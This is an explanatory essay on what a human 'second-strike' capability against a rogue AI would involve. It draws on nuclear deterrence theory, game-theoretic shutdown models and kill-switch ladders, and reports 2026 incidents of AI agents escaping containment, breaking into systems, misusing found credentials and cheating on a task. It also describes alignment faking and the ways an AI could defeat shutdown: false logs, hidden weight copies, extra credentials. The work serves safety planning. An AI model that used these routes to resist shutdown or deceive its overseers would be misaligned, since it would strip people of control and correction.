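# What a human second-strike force against a misaligned AI would consist of

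## What does "second strike" mean when the attacker is an AI?

A second-strike force is the part of a country's arsenal that can still hit back after an enemy has attacked first. The idea comes from the nuclear strategy of the 1950s, when American analysts worried that a surprise Soviet attack might leave the United States unable to retaliate. Some researchers now ask what the people who could stop a rogue AI would have left if it set out to disable them. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users do not want, and a rogue AI is a misaligned AI that is already acting outside human control.

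The nuclear version of the question has seventy years of argument behind it, and a good deal of that argument carries over.

### The nuclear idea

A first strike is an opening attack meant to leave the other side unable to retaliate. Planners aim it at missiles, bombers, submarines and command posts rather than cities or industry, and call this counterforce targeting. If it worked completely, the attacker would have won, because the victim's cities would be exposed and the victim could no longer threaten to retaliate.

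Now suppose the victim still has one missile submarine at sea. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have written on AI and nuclear deterrence, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a single boat could carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker who destroyed everything else would still face ruin, so attacking first gains nothing. This is deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which makes an attack unlikely to succeed. A force that can survive an attack also gives its own government less reason to fire on an ambiguous warning, because the government knows it can still retaliate later.

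The classic statement is *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), an essay for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It objected that people were counting weapons without asking how many would survive an attack. One journalist had argued that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter ten thousand Soviet missiles. Wohlstetter replied that this assumed the bombs would reach their targets. Even if the bombers were at ten separate bases, in shelters strong enough to survive at the edge of a bomb crater, the chance of one of them surviving the attack was about one in a million.

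Survival was also only one of Wohlstetter's six hurdles. A force has to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms. It has to survive the attack. Its commanders have to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapons then have to reach enemy territory, get past the air defenses, and destroy their targets despite any shelters. Failing at any one of these makes the force useless, so a sensible enemy will look for the one where it is weakest.

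### How forces survive, and what threatens them

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, Belfer Center, 2017) names three strategies that military planners have relied on: hardening, concealment and redundancy. Missile silos are the standard example of hardening. Submarines depend on concealment. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar almost entirely, and the boats are so quiet that, as Winter-Levy remarked, they sometimes collide with each other underwater. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which crews drive between hiding places, under netting or through tunnels, often at night or under cloud cover.

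Hiding a weapon makes it harder to command. Wohlstetter noted that Polaris submarines seemed very likely to survive an attack but poorly equipped to receive orders afterward, because an enemy could jam long-distance signals or destroy the stations that sent them. Governments have responded by duplicating their command systems. According to Lalwani, the American nuclear command and communication system has more than 150 component systems, including satellites, radars, and fixed and mobile command centers. Some countries have dug bunkers 700 meters deep. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation automatically if the national leadership was gone.

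The protection that hardening and concealment give retaliatory forces is not permanent. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had roughly a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo; Lieber and Press put the figure in 2017 at about 90 percent. Concealment is also getting harder. *The Standstill Conundrum* (Gottemoeller 2021) describes commercial satellites that photograph the same spot several times a day, through darkness and cloud, and software that sorts the pictures fast enough to be useful for targeting. Gottemoeller, a former American arms negotiator, expected that in 20 to 25 years the major nuclear powers would lose the ability to hide their retaliatory forces.

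That forecast may well be too gloomy. Gottemoeller concedes that hitting a large moving force in real time would be extraordinarily difficult, and the people hiding the missiles can respond with decoys or more netting. An attacker also cannot rehearse a strike on every submarine at once, and missing even one would be enough to spoil it. Much of a second-strike force's safety comes from the attacker's doubt that a strike would work. Wohlstetter warned, however, that only the attacker's uncertainty deters, and that it should not be confused with the defender's.

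### What an AI's first strike would be

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Running it takes compute, meaning specialized chips and the machines around them, which companies house by the thousand in data centers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. An agent is a model that can use software tools to do things like write and run code or send messages, and can keep working for hours or days without a person directing each step.

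Winter-Levy and Lalwani list three ways for a state to undermine a rival's second strike. It can destroy the weapons, disable the networks that carry the orders, or build missile defenses good enough to stop the retaliation. An AI's options match these more closely than one might expect.

An AI that takes over the systems people would use to respond has done the equivalent of destroying their weapons. An engineer locked out of a data center's controls can't respond, just as an air force can't retaliate once its bombers are destroyed. Misleading the people in charge is equivalent to attacking command networks, because the switch still works but nobody gives the order to use it. An AI that copies itself onto machines beyond its operators' reach has an effect similar to missile defense, because people can carry out their entire response and still not stop it.

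Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, could spread copies of itself across the internet like a computer virus, persuade people to leave it plugged in, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. They think it could do this easily. Their argument rests on the system's incentives and assumed abilities, so it is weaker for a system closer to human level, which might succeed at one of these and fail at another.

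Satellites can detect nuclear missiles within minutes of launch. An AI's first strike could instead consist of a copied file and some false reports, and its victims might not know for weeks that it had happened.

A human reply is anything that takes away what the AI needs after such a move. People might shut off its compute or power supply, destroy the buildings that house its hardware, cut the networks, or use other AI models against it. They might also withhold their own labor or fall back on institutions that work without computers.

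*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar idea that is easy to confuse with this one, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which governments hold back from destabilizing AI projects because rivals could sabotage them. That arrangement threatens a government, which has cities and an economy to lose, while a second-strike force against a rogue AI targets the AI itself.

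### Three tests for any means of reply

Wohlstetter's hurdles reduce to three questions about each of these options. Does it survive the AI's opening move? Can people use it? Does it damage something the AI needs or values?

Survival depends on hardening, concealment and redundancy, as it does for missiles, but independence matters most. An option is independent if it still works when the systems an AI might control have failed or been turned against their operators. A remote shutdown command that travels over the same network as the AI may not be independent. A breaker that a technician throws by hand is more likely to be, provided the technician can get into the building.

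Use covers every step from the attack to the response. Somebody has to notice the attack, work out who is responsible, decide what to do, and get the instruction to a person who can carry it out. The middle two steps are harder than they sound. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Those who blamed China and those who blamed an AI wanted very different and incompatible responses. Wohlstetter's peacetime hurdle also applies here, because owners will eventually disconnect an emergency stop that goes off by mistake every month.

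The test of damage covers the last three hurdles, and a defender can make it much harder to pass. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in a city of 900,000 without shelters. The same result would take about 60 weapons with good shelters, and perhaps more than a thousand with deep rock shelters. Spare copies protect an AI roughly as shelters protect a city. One successful shutdown is enough if a single copy runs in one building, but if a thousand copies run in places nobody has listed, shutting down nine hundred of them may achieve very little.

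"Needs or values" is deliberately broad. An AI needs compute, electricity and, for now, the people who maintain both. What it values is harder to know. An AI indifferent to its own survival might still care a great deal about a project that a shutdown would ruin. But *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper with funding from Los Alamos National Laboratory, expresses doubt that the prospect of such a loss would change the AI's choice.

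### Where the comparison bends

Once the first missiles have landed, nuclear retaliation kills people on the other side without undoing the damage to the victim's cities, which is why strategists have worried for decades about whether anyone would really order it. Shutting down a rogue AI, by contrast, may end the attack as well as punish the AI, so people would have a reason to do it even if the threat of shutdown had failed to deter the attack.

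A switch that can stop an AI after it attacks can also stop it before, so in the vocabulary of nuclear strategy it is a counterforce weapon as well as a second-strike one. Nuclear forces have some of this ambiguity, since, as Gottemoeller notes, accurate submarine missiles could take part in a first strike, but for an off switch there is hardly any distinction between first-strike and second-strike capability.

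*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this as a small game in which people choose between trusting an AI and preempting it, and the AI chooses between cooperating and fighting. Trusting an AI that fights is a catastrophe for people. If they preempt one that would have cooperated, they lose its benefits and bear the expense of the shutdown, and the AI gets a payoff of zero. So people who grow suspicious enough should act first. An AI that expects this has a reason to move sooner, and Rendall and colleagues conclude that both sides might have an incentive to strike first even if both would rather cooperate. A submarine at sea calms a crisis because it can punish an attack but can't prevent one. An off switch doesn't give the AI that reassurance, because people can use it preemptively.

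Ownership is another difference. As far as the public knows, only the president can order an American nuclear launch, and the weapons are old, simple and scattered. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, stress that the weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, though they allow that the systems carrying launch orders might be open to attack. The means of reply to an AI are mostly modern, networked civilian equipment in private hands. Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and a Salesforce subsidiary were building emergency brakes, and that strong AI systems have no single plug to pull because they run across many computers.

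Private ownership provides a kind of redundancy, because many separate owners have different equipment. But nobody planned it as a force, and no one person commands it. There is also little secrecy, because developers train AI on public discussions of how to counter AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* compares this to giving an adversary one's war plans.

The last difference may be the most serious. A nuclear planner can count damage to the enemy separately from damage at home, but much of the damage from a strike on an AI would fall on both sides. Hospitals, for example, depend on the power grid, the internet and, increasingly, the same data centers that run AI models. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) writes that before taking one of the most drastic measures, people would have to know that it would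 hurt the AI's ability to threaten them more than it hurt their own ability to keep responding. If the AI could recover from backups while people could not restore their power, the strike would have helped the AI.

### Known machines, or the whole world

How hard all this is depends heavily on where the AI is running.

In the easier case, the AI runs on identifiable machines. That was the situation in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models acted far outside OpenAI, but their weights did not leave it. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) observes, somebody could eventually have found the right machines and unplugged them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and reports that the company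 quarantined the weights of the model chiefly responsible. The test of damage is nearly trivial in a case like this, but it remains uncertain whether anyone would notice in time and whether the controls would still work.

In the harder case, copies of the AI are running across the world on machines whose owners may not know about them. Vermeer considers only this case, and also assumes that the AI is deeply integrated with key systems and can function without human maintainers. The paper excludes local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, because they lack global reach.

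The two cases differ in whether a working copy of the weights exists outside the building with enough compute to run it. A stolen copy does no harm until it can run. The change from one case to the other could be quick, and people might not notice it. They could shut down every machine they knew about and think they had stopped the AI while a copy ran elsewhere. The cheap and precise options are therefore most valuable early on, when the evidence against the AI is likely to be weakest.

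Participants in the RAND exercise faced the harder case, and many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. But the scenario assumed that spread, so their pessimism is evidence about how people would fare once an AI had spread that far, not about how likely it is to do so.

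## How likely must a human reply be to change an AI's choice?

A human reply can be far from certain and still deter an AI from attacking. It only has to be likely enough that the AI expects to do worse by attacking than by staying under human control. How likely the reply must be depends mostly on how much the AI stands to gain from attacking.

### The threshold

Four quantities are enough for a rough answer. V is what the AI gets if it attacks and no human reply succeeds, L is what it gets if it attacks and a reply succeeds, and B is what it gets if it stays compliant. The fourth, s, is the AI's own estimate of the chance that a reply survives the first strike, that somebody orders it, and that it succeeds.

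An AI that attacks gets L with probability s and V the rest of the time, so attacking is worth sL + (1 − s)V on average. Complying is worth B. The threat of a reply therefore deters the AI when

B > sL + (1 − s)V,

which rearranges to

s > (V − B) / (V − L).

The numerator is what the AI gives up by complying, and the denominator is how much worse an attack turns out for the AI if the human reply succeeds.

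If V is 100 and L is 0, s must be above 0.10 when compliance gives the AI 90, above 0.40 when it gives 60, and above 0.90 when it gives 10. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real system.

A weak force can be enough to deter an AI with modest goals. If an AI wants to run a laboratory well, and its owners already let it do nine-tenths of what it wants there, attacking would risk all of that to gain the last tenth. A one-in-ten chance of losing everything should therefore hold it back. An AI that wants most of the world's compute for a project no one would approve gets very little from complying, so only a nearly certain reply would deter it. People may not know which kind of AI they are facing.

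A high s is also hard to reach, because s is the product of the chances that a reply survives, is ordered and works. If the AI puts each chance at 50 percent, s is about 0.13, which still deters the AI with modest goals. At 80 percent each, s is about 0.51. For s to exceed 0.90, each chance has to be about 97 percent.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, used the same kind of threshold for the Soviet Union in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). His "critical risk" was the probability Soviet leaders would have to assign to an American attack before they preferred to strike first. The values in such a calculation are utilities, numbers that reflect how someone chooses among gambles as well as sure things, so they already include any dislike of risk. Ellsberg also wanted a wide margin above the threshold, because the estimates might be wrong, circumstances might change,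 and the other side might act on impulse or through unauthorized subordinates. An s of 0.41 therefore gives little assurance when the threshold is 0.40.

Nuclear planners can compensate for an uncertain reply by making it more destructive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike as (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is a cost the attacker pays either way. If I is zero and D is 100, the attacker needs a prize of about 11 when the strike is 90 percent likely to succeed and 900 when it is 10 percent likely to. Doubling D doubles both figures. The equivalent against an AI would be to push L below zero, and it's hard to see how people could do that. Shutdown is already close to the worst thing they can do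 to most goals an AI might have, so they have to rely on s and B.

### When the off switch is the reason to attack

People control much of B. An AI gains little from behaving well if it expects them to switch it off anyway.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, from January 2026, quantifies this. Its game between people and an AI builds on a simpler calculation about the AI alone. The AI earns one unit of reward for each time step it keeps running. A reward one step away counts for γ times as much as a reward now, where the discount factor γ is close to 1 for a patient AI. At each step, people shut the AI down permanently with a fixed probability p. The AI can instead confront them, at a one-time loss of C. The paper assumes that a confrontation always succeeds and that afterward nobody can ever shut the AI down.

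Complying forever is then worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)), and confronting at once is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C. The AI does better by confronting whenever C is below

C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

If an AI has a discount factor of 0.99 and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown per step, compliance is worth 50.25 steps' worth of reward and a takeover is worth 99, before subtracting any losses from the confrontation. The AI would therefore accept losses of up to 48.75 steps' worth of reward to remove the danger of shutdown. A less patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent chance of shutdown, would accept losses of only 3.74. With a discount factor of 0.5, the AI never confronts anyone, even if it would lose nothing in the confrontation and faces an even chance of shutdown at every step, because it places so little value on future reward.

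Raising p, the chance of shutdown per step, from 1 to 5 percent raises the largest loss the patient AI would accept to take over from about 49 to about 82. Lowering p to zero brings that figure to −1, which means the AI wouldn't take over even if doing so involved no loss. The AI in this model earns the same reward per step after a takeover as before, so its only motive for taking over is to avoid being shut down. On these assumptions, a government that tried to make AI safer by shutting systems down more readily would give every patient, misaligned system a stronger reason to strike first.

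The assumption that takeovers always succeed matters a great deal, though. It sets s at zero, so the people in the model have no second strike at all. The paper's broad claim that misaligned AIs will almost always have an incentive to confront depends on that, or at least on confrontation being cheap. Suppose instead that a takeover costs nothing but fails with probability s, and that failure leaves the AI with nothing. Then V is 99, L is 0, and B is the value of complying:

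| Chance per step that people shut down a compliant AI | Value of complying (B) | Reply needed to deter (s above) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | none |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 0.83 |

Restraint toward a compliant AI can evidently deter an attack as well as force can. Cutting the chance of shutdown from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per step lowers the required chance of a human reply from about 50 percent to 8 percent, and improving the odds of a reply by that much would take a great deal of new hardware. Real cases are probably less favorable, because an ambitious AI would gain more than safety from a takeover, and restraint would not remove that part of its motive. The AI in the model also either attacks at once or never does, because its strength doesn't change. An AI that expected to grow stronger would have a reason to wait, but the risk of shutdown would make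 waiting dangerous.

Nuclear strategists had a partial answer to this problem. Ellsberg advised protecting the retaliatory force in ways that added little to its ability to strike first, for example with Polaris submarines or mobile missiles. He contrasted these with a plan to put unprotected, slow-reacting missiles at fixed sites in Europe. A surprise attack would have destroyed those missiles, so they were useful mainly for striking first. They would have made Soviet leaders more afraid of an American attack without making a Soviet attack much riskier. An emergency shutdown that an AI could disable in its opening move has the same defect, because humans could use it only against an AI that was still complying.

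In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined how fear of this kind might increase a small initial chance of attack as each side came to fear what the other feared, even if both were reasoning well.

### Why the two sides might fight anyway

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe the relation between people and a misaligned AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. In their version, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

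A human "attack" here includes ordinary business decisions. A company that owns a partly misaligned AI loses money on whatever the AI does for its own ends, so it has a strong reason to retrain or replace the AI, as it would any faulty software, and the law allows it to. The model is meant for AIs of moderate power, because people can switch off a much weaker AI and no reply is likely to succeed against a much stronger one.

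The AI's 5,000 assumes that nobody hits back. If a reply would take everything from it with probability s, attacking peaceful humans is worth less than the 3,000 from peace once s passes 0.40, the same figure as in the middle case above. (Salib and Goldstein point out that only the order of the payoffs matters for the dilemma. The threshold does depend on their size: in a variant where a lone attacker gets 3,999, it falls to 0.25.)

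That still doesn't produce peace, because a reply strong enough to deter the AI doesn't make people any less tempted to attack. They still get 5,000 rather than 3,000 by attacking an AI that leaves them alone. An AI that expects them to do so gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by waiting, so it has reason to attack anyway. The fear of a counterattack also gives whichever side moves first a reason to make its attack total, which for an AI means targeting people's means of reply first.

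The same reasoning explains why Salib and Goldstein expect little from legal penalties. An AI that expects to be shut down whether or not it behaves has nothing to lose. B then equals L and the fraction equals 1, so even a certain reply would give it no reason to behave. They propose raising B by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI with something to keep, and more to earn, would have a reason to avoid penalties. They think a bare right not to be deleted would help much less, because honoring it would burden people, who could later withdraw it.

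An AI with money could also buy compute and make itself harder to stop. Salib and Goldstein judge this worry weaker than it looks. Given the threshold, their judgment depends on whether the rights raise the value of compliance enough to make up for the reduced chance of a successful reply. That is uncertain and probably differs from one AI to another.

Most conflicts between states end in a deal, which a prisoner's dilemma leaves no room for. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* therefore uses a standard model that treats war as a bet over a pot of resources, part of which the fighting destroys. If each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each expects 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent of the original pot, from fighting. Both sides would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 40 percent. They fight only if something stops them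 from finding such a division or from trusting that it will hold.

The two sides may misjudge each other's strength. If each side in the example thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 56 percent of the pot, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein expects mistakes like this to be common between people and AIs, because test scores don't translate into odds of victory, no earlier war offers a guide, and both sides have reason to bluff. Many people may also assume that an AI could never win, and so see no need to bargain. A human threat therefore won't deter an AI that believes the reply would fail, even if the reply would in fact work.

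A shift in power can also give the declining side a reason to fight now, because it can foresee having to accept worse terms later. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from becoming a nuclear power. People are likely to be the declining side against AI systems, which gain ability with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps. A reply with a 50 percent chance of success this year might have a 20 percent chance next year. An AI that gets 60 by complying would then comply this year and attack next year, so deterrence would do little more than delay the attack. People who expected that would have reason to shut the AI down now.

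Promises are also hard to believe when keeping them changes who is stronger. In Goldstein's example, an AI that agrees to keep an off switch becomes weaker by agreeing, and has no guarantee that people won't use the switch the next day. People also have trouble making their side of the bargain believable. According to the lecture notes *credible commitments*, a threat is a burden to its maker when it fails, while a promise is a burden when it succeeds. Threatening to shut down an AI if it attacks requires little of its owners as long as it behaves. Keeping a promise not to shut it down if it doesn't attack means running a system they would rather replace, perhaps for years.

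Goldstein adds that a war between people and an AI would have few natural stopping points. States have sometimes spared each other's cities because each had cities to lose. An AI may have no civilians or territory, and its data centers may be inside human cities. One suggestion is to publish a list in advance that matches each human city to a cluster of computers, so that both sides know what a limited reply would look like. The idea is ingenious, but it assumes that the AI cares about particular clusters.

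### What else a threat needs

The threshold assumes that the AI knows what would trigger a reply and believes that the reply would come. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for deterrence that cover both assumptions. The list concerns governments that threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, but it applies to a rogue AI with few changes.

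The first three conditions concern the red line, the act that triggers the reply. The other side must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and those making the threat must be able to monitor it and explain it clearly. Explaining it should be easy, since developers can put a rule such as "Don't copy your weights" into an AI's training or instructions. Monitoring is much harder, because a successful copy may leave no trace that anyone notices. MIRI also warns of "salami slicing", in which the other side advances in steps too small to justify a response. An AI that collects one more permission each week could gain great influence over its owners without ever crossing a line.

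Two more conditions are credible capability and credible will. MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a rival's project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have hit. Reaching only some targets is an even bigger problem against an AI with spare copies. Will depends on who would have to give the order. Threats are hard to believe because carrying them out usually leaves the threatener worse off. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists ways around this, including binding oneself irrevocably and staking something one would lose by backing down. Both would make a human reply more believable to an AI, but would also make a false alarm more dangerous.

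The sixth condition, which the threshold measures, is that the threatened cost exceeds the gain from the forbidden act. MIRI thinks delay alone is too small a cost when an AI stands to gain dominance over the world. Shutdown is also too small a cost for an AI that could restart from a backup a week later, because its L is hardly lower than its V.

The last condition is that the other side responds to costs and benefits at all, though MIRI doesn't require it to be perfectly rational. One can usually assume that governments respond this way.

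### An AI that ignores threats

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues that we can't assume deterrence will work on a rogue AI. Deterrence needs an adversary that notices threats, weighs them and changes its behavior to avoid punishment, and an uncontrolled AI may not make decisions that way. The paper argues that once an AI can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power and energy, sanctions, lawsuits and even military force may stop mattering to it.

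This conflates two problems. If force can't reach the AI, s is close to zero, and the threshold correctly implies that there's no deterrence because there's no effective reply. The deeper problem is an AI that could lose everything but doesn't take that into account.

There is some evidence against the deeper version. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of its model Claude, and the model reasoned that it should "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed its safety tests. A system that hides its goals to avoid correction is responding to what it expects people to do. The planning that would make an AI dangerous also makes it likely to notice a threat. But the model responded by hiding its goals, which is one way to lower s. An AI that responds to threats may therefore prepare more carefully rather than give up.

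Some AIs would have good reason to ignore a threat. One that can finish what it wants within an hour would lose little from a shutdown the next day. If it has secured 95 of a possible 100 before the reply lands, and compliance would have given it 60, the formula gives a required s of 8, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. An AI whose owners have already scheduled its replacement also has little to lose from a shutdown. Others might attack without weighing the threat, because of a fault in training or because one copy among thousands behaved differently from the rest.

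Against all of these, people can fall back on denial. Deterrence by denial still requires the AI to believe that an attack would fail, but stopping the attack doesn't depend on the AI's beliefs or cooperation. MIRI notes that strategists often regard denial as more stable and less likely to escalate than punishment, but that it may not deter unless it makes failure almost certain. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* recommends disciplined monitoring, an air-gapped machine for studying rogue AI in realistic conditions, and dedicated teams with resources already in place, all of which would be useful even against an AI that ignored every threat.

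Denial depends on the actual chance that a reply works, whatever the AI thinks that chance is. The AI's estimate can be far off, because it may overlook a reply it has never heard of or fear one that would fail. If a reply has a 30 percent chance of working and the AI judges that chance correctly, the reply would not deter an AI that gets 10 out of 100 by complying, but it would still stop about three in ten such attacks.

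## Could people switch off the computers it runs on?

The simplest response to a rogue AI is to switch off the computers it runs on. This is easy if the AI is in one known building and the operator is willing to help. Vermeer, the RAND researcher, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" because somebody can unplug a cable, but that a worldwide one would be almost impossible. Many cases would fall between these two, with the AI running on machines that people could find but whose owners won't or can't act in time.

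There are several kinds of switch, and different companies control them. Software switches can stop a single account or job with little other damage, but a capable AI might tamper with them. A circuit breaker is much harder to tamper with, but it shuts down everything else on the same circuit.

### From one account to the power grid

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *AI Kill Switches*, a guide by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in November 2026. The guide sorts kill switches by "intervention level", the part of the system where somebody steps in. The levels range from chips and buildings to software and communications. Each switch has an "intervention owner", the organization with technical control of it, which may be neither the AI's developer nor its owner.

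Shutdown measures at every level can be narrow or broad. A data center's operator can disconnect one chip or the whole site, and a network company can block one address or cut the links among many. A physical shutdown is therefore not always broader than a software one. Blocking an address may be enough to stop someone misusing a commercial model, but an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once.

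To choose what to switch off, people have to know where the incident is coming from, what least disruptive action would end it, who can take that action, and how to reach them. They also need a way to check that it worked. Refineries and chemical plants have had standard emergency shutdown systems for years, but those systems act on equipment whose location is already known.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, arranges the responses as a ladder. The top rung is the least precise and does the most collateral damage. A "deployer" in this scheme is a company that puts a model to use, which it may have obtained from someone else.

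| Rung | Who holds it | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has keys and accounts that people don't know about |
| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines outside the developer's control |
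| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer, or is under the AI's influence |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operators | One missed connection is enough to defeat it, and the legal powers are doubtful |
| 6. Disconnection from the power grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site going, or the AI uses machines abroad |

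Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could itself cause several of the six rungs to fail. It might deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, show them false monitoring data, or take over the computers that carry the order. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first four rungs has a one-in-five chance of failing. All four would fail together once in 625 cases if the failures were independent, but about once in five if one set of false records could defeat them all. Having more rungs therefore adds little protection if the same trick works on all of them.

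### Revoking its credentials

An agent needs credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, to use other people's systems. Revoking one does very little collateral damage, because the service that issued it stops accepting it and nothing else is affected. However, the agent keeps running, with access to fewer systems.

A developer can revoke the credentials it gave the agent, but not ones it doesn't know about, and it may be unable to revoke those that other companies issued. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had used developer keys they found online to get data from the US Census Bureau. The keys probably belonged to strangers, in which case only those strangers or the Bureau could have canceled them. Another OpenAI model, while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task, posted a researcher's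 access token for the code-hosting site GitHub in a public repository, where anyone could have copied it.

The agents took no confidential federal records in these incidents. The July break-in at Hugging Face was more serious and involved compromised accounts at four services. Defenders in a case like that have to contact each service separately, and an agent still running can acquire new credentials while they do.

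### Halting the model

A developer that runs a model on its own machines can stop the model's output directly. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for doing this on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* promises that output will stop within 35 seconds of a decision to halt a job.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room stops a research job, such as a training run or a test. The job has to keep requesting output from the model. Other AI models monitor that model's reasoning and actions, and can raise an alert or pause the job. To stop the job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of permissions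 that may be slightly out of date. OpenAI wants to make the halt immediate.

If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the system is working again. Engineers call this "failing closed". It's very useful against a first strike, because an AI that disabled Control Room would cut off its own output. The AI would have to corrupt the permission check instead, which is presumably harder. But any breakdown also halts OpenAI's frontier research, so the company would have a reason to relax the rule if breakdowns became common.

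The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI has separate tools for taking down the models it offers to the public.

An incident on September 20, about seven weeks before the announcement, had shown how a shutdown can fail. A research model found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep its training environment offline, and used it to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

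Detecting the problem and getting a person's attention took only 18 minutes in total. The failure was in the switch, and apparently nobody promptly confirmed that the run had ended. The incident supports CSET's advice to plan how to verify an intervention.

Later that month, OpenAI announced that it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked its fixes and finished more tests designed to break them. It also abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned a new one. In August it had already announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

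OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

The pauses are good evidence that a developer will sometimes stop its own models at considerable expense. They are weak evidence about harder cases, because OpenAI was responsible for the problem, controlled the jobs and needed no outsider's consent, and the model wasn't resisting shutdown.

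### Copies the developer can't reach

Control Room works because OpenAI's software requests permission from it. A copy of the weights on someone else's machines would run under different software, which would not need to request that permission.

Copies that weren't stolen can also be out of reach. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and a shutdown at the developer can't affect the downloaded copies. Others license a model to companies that run it privately. Colgan and colleagues base their main example on this kind of license.

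In the example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model whose weights are not public and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased machines in a colocation data center, a building where many companies rent space and power. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into the systems of a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It starts extracting money from them disguised as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the people trying to stop it.

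The first rung fails because the agent gives the firm false logs, so the firm doesn't notice. Revoking the agent's credentials doesn't work because it has created more through the firm's verified billing account, and no one has a complete list. The third rung fails because the developer's license restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines. A 35-second halt at the developer's own data center wouldn't affect the agent.

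None of this requires a superintelligence. Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately capable system on identifiable machines because they think a power shutdown would be most useful in that case. If a catastrophe threatened civilization, officials might quickly disregard the legal and organizational obstacles.

People would also have to search beyond the AI industry's biggest data centers. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so a rogue AI could run at sites that are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

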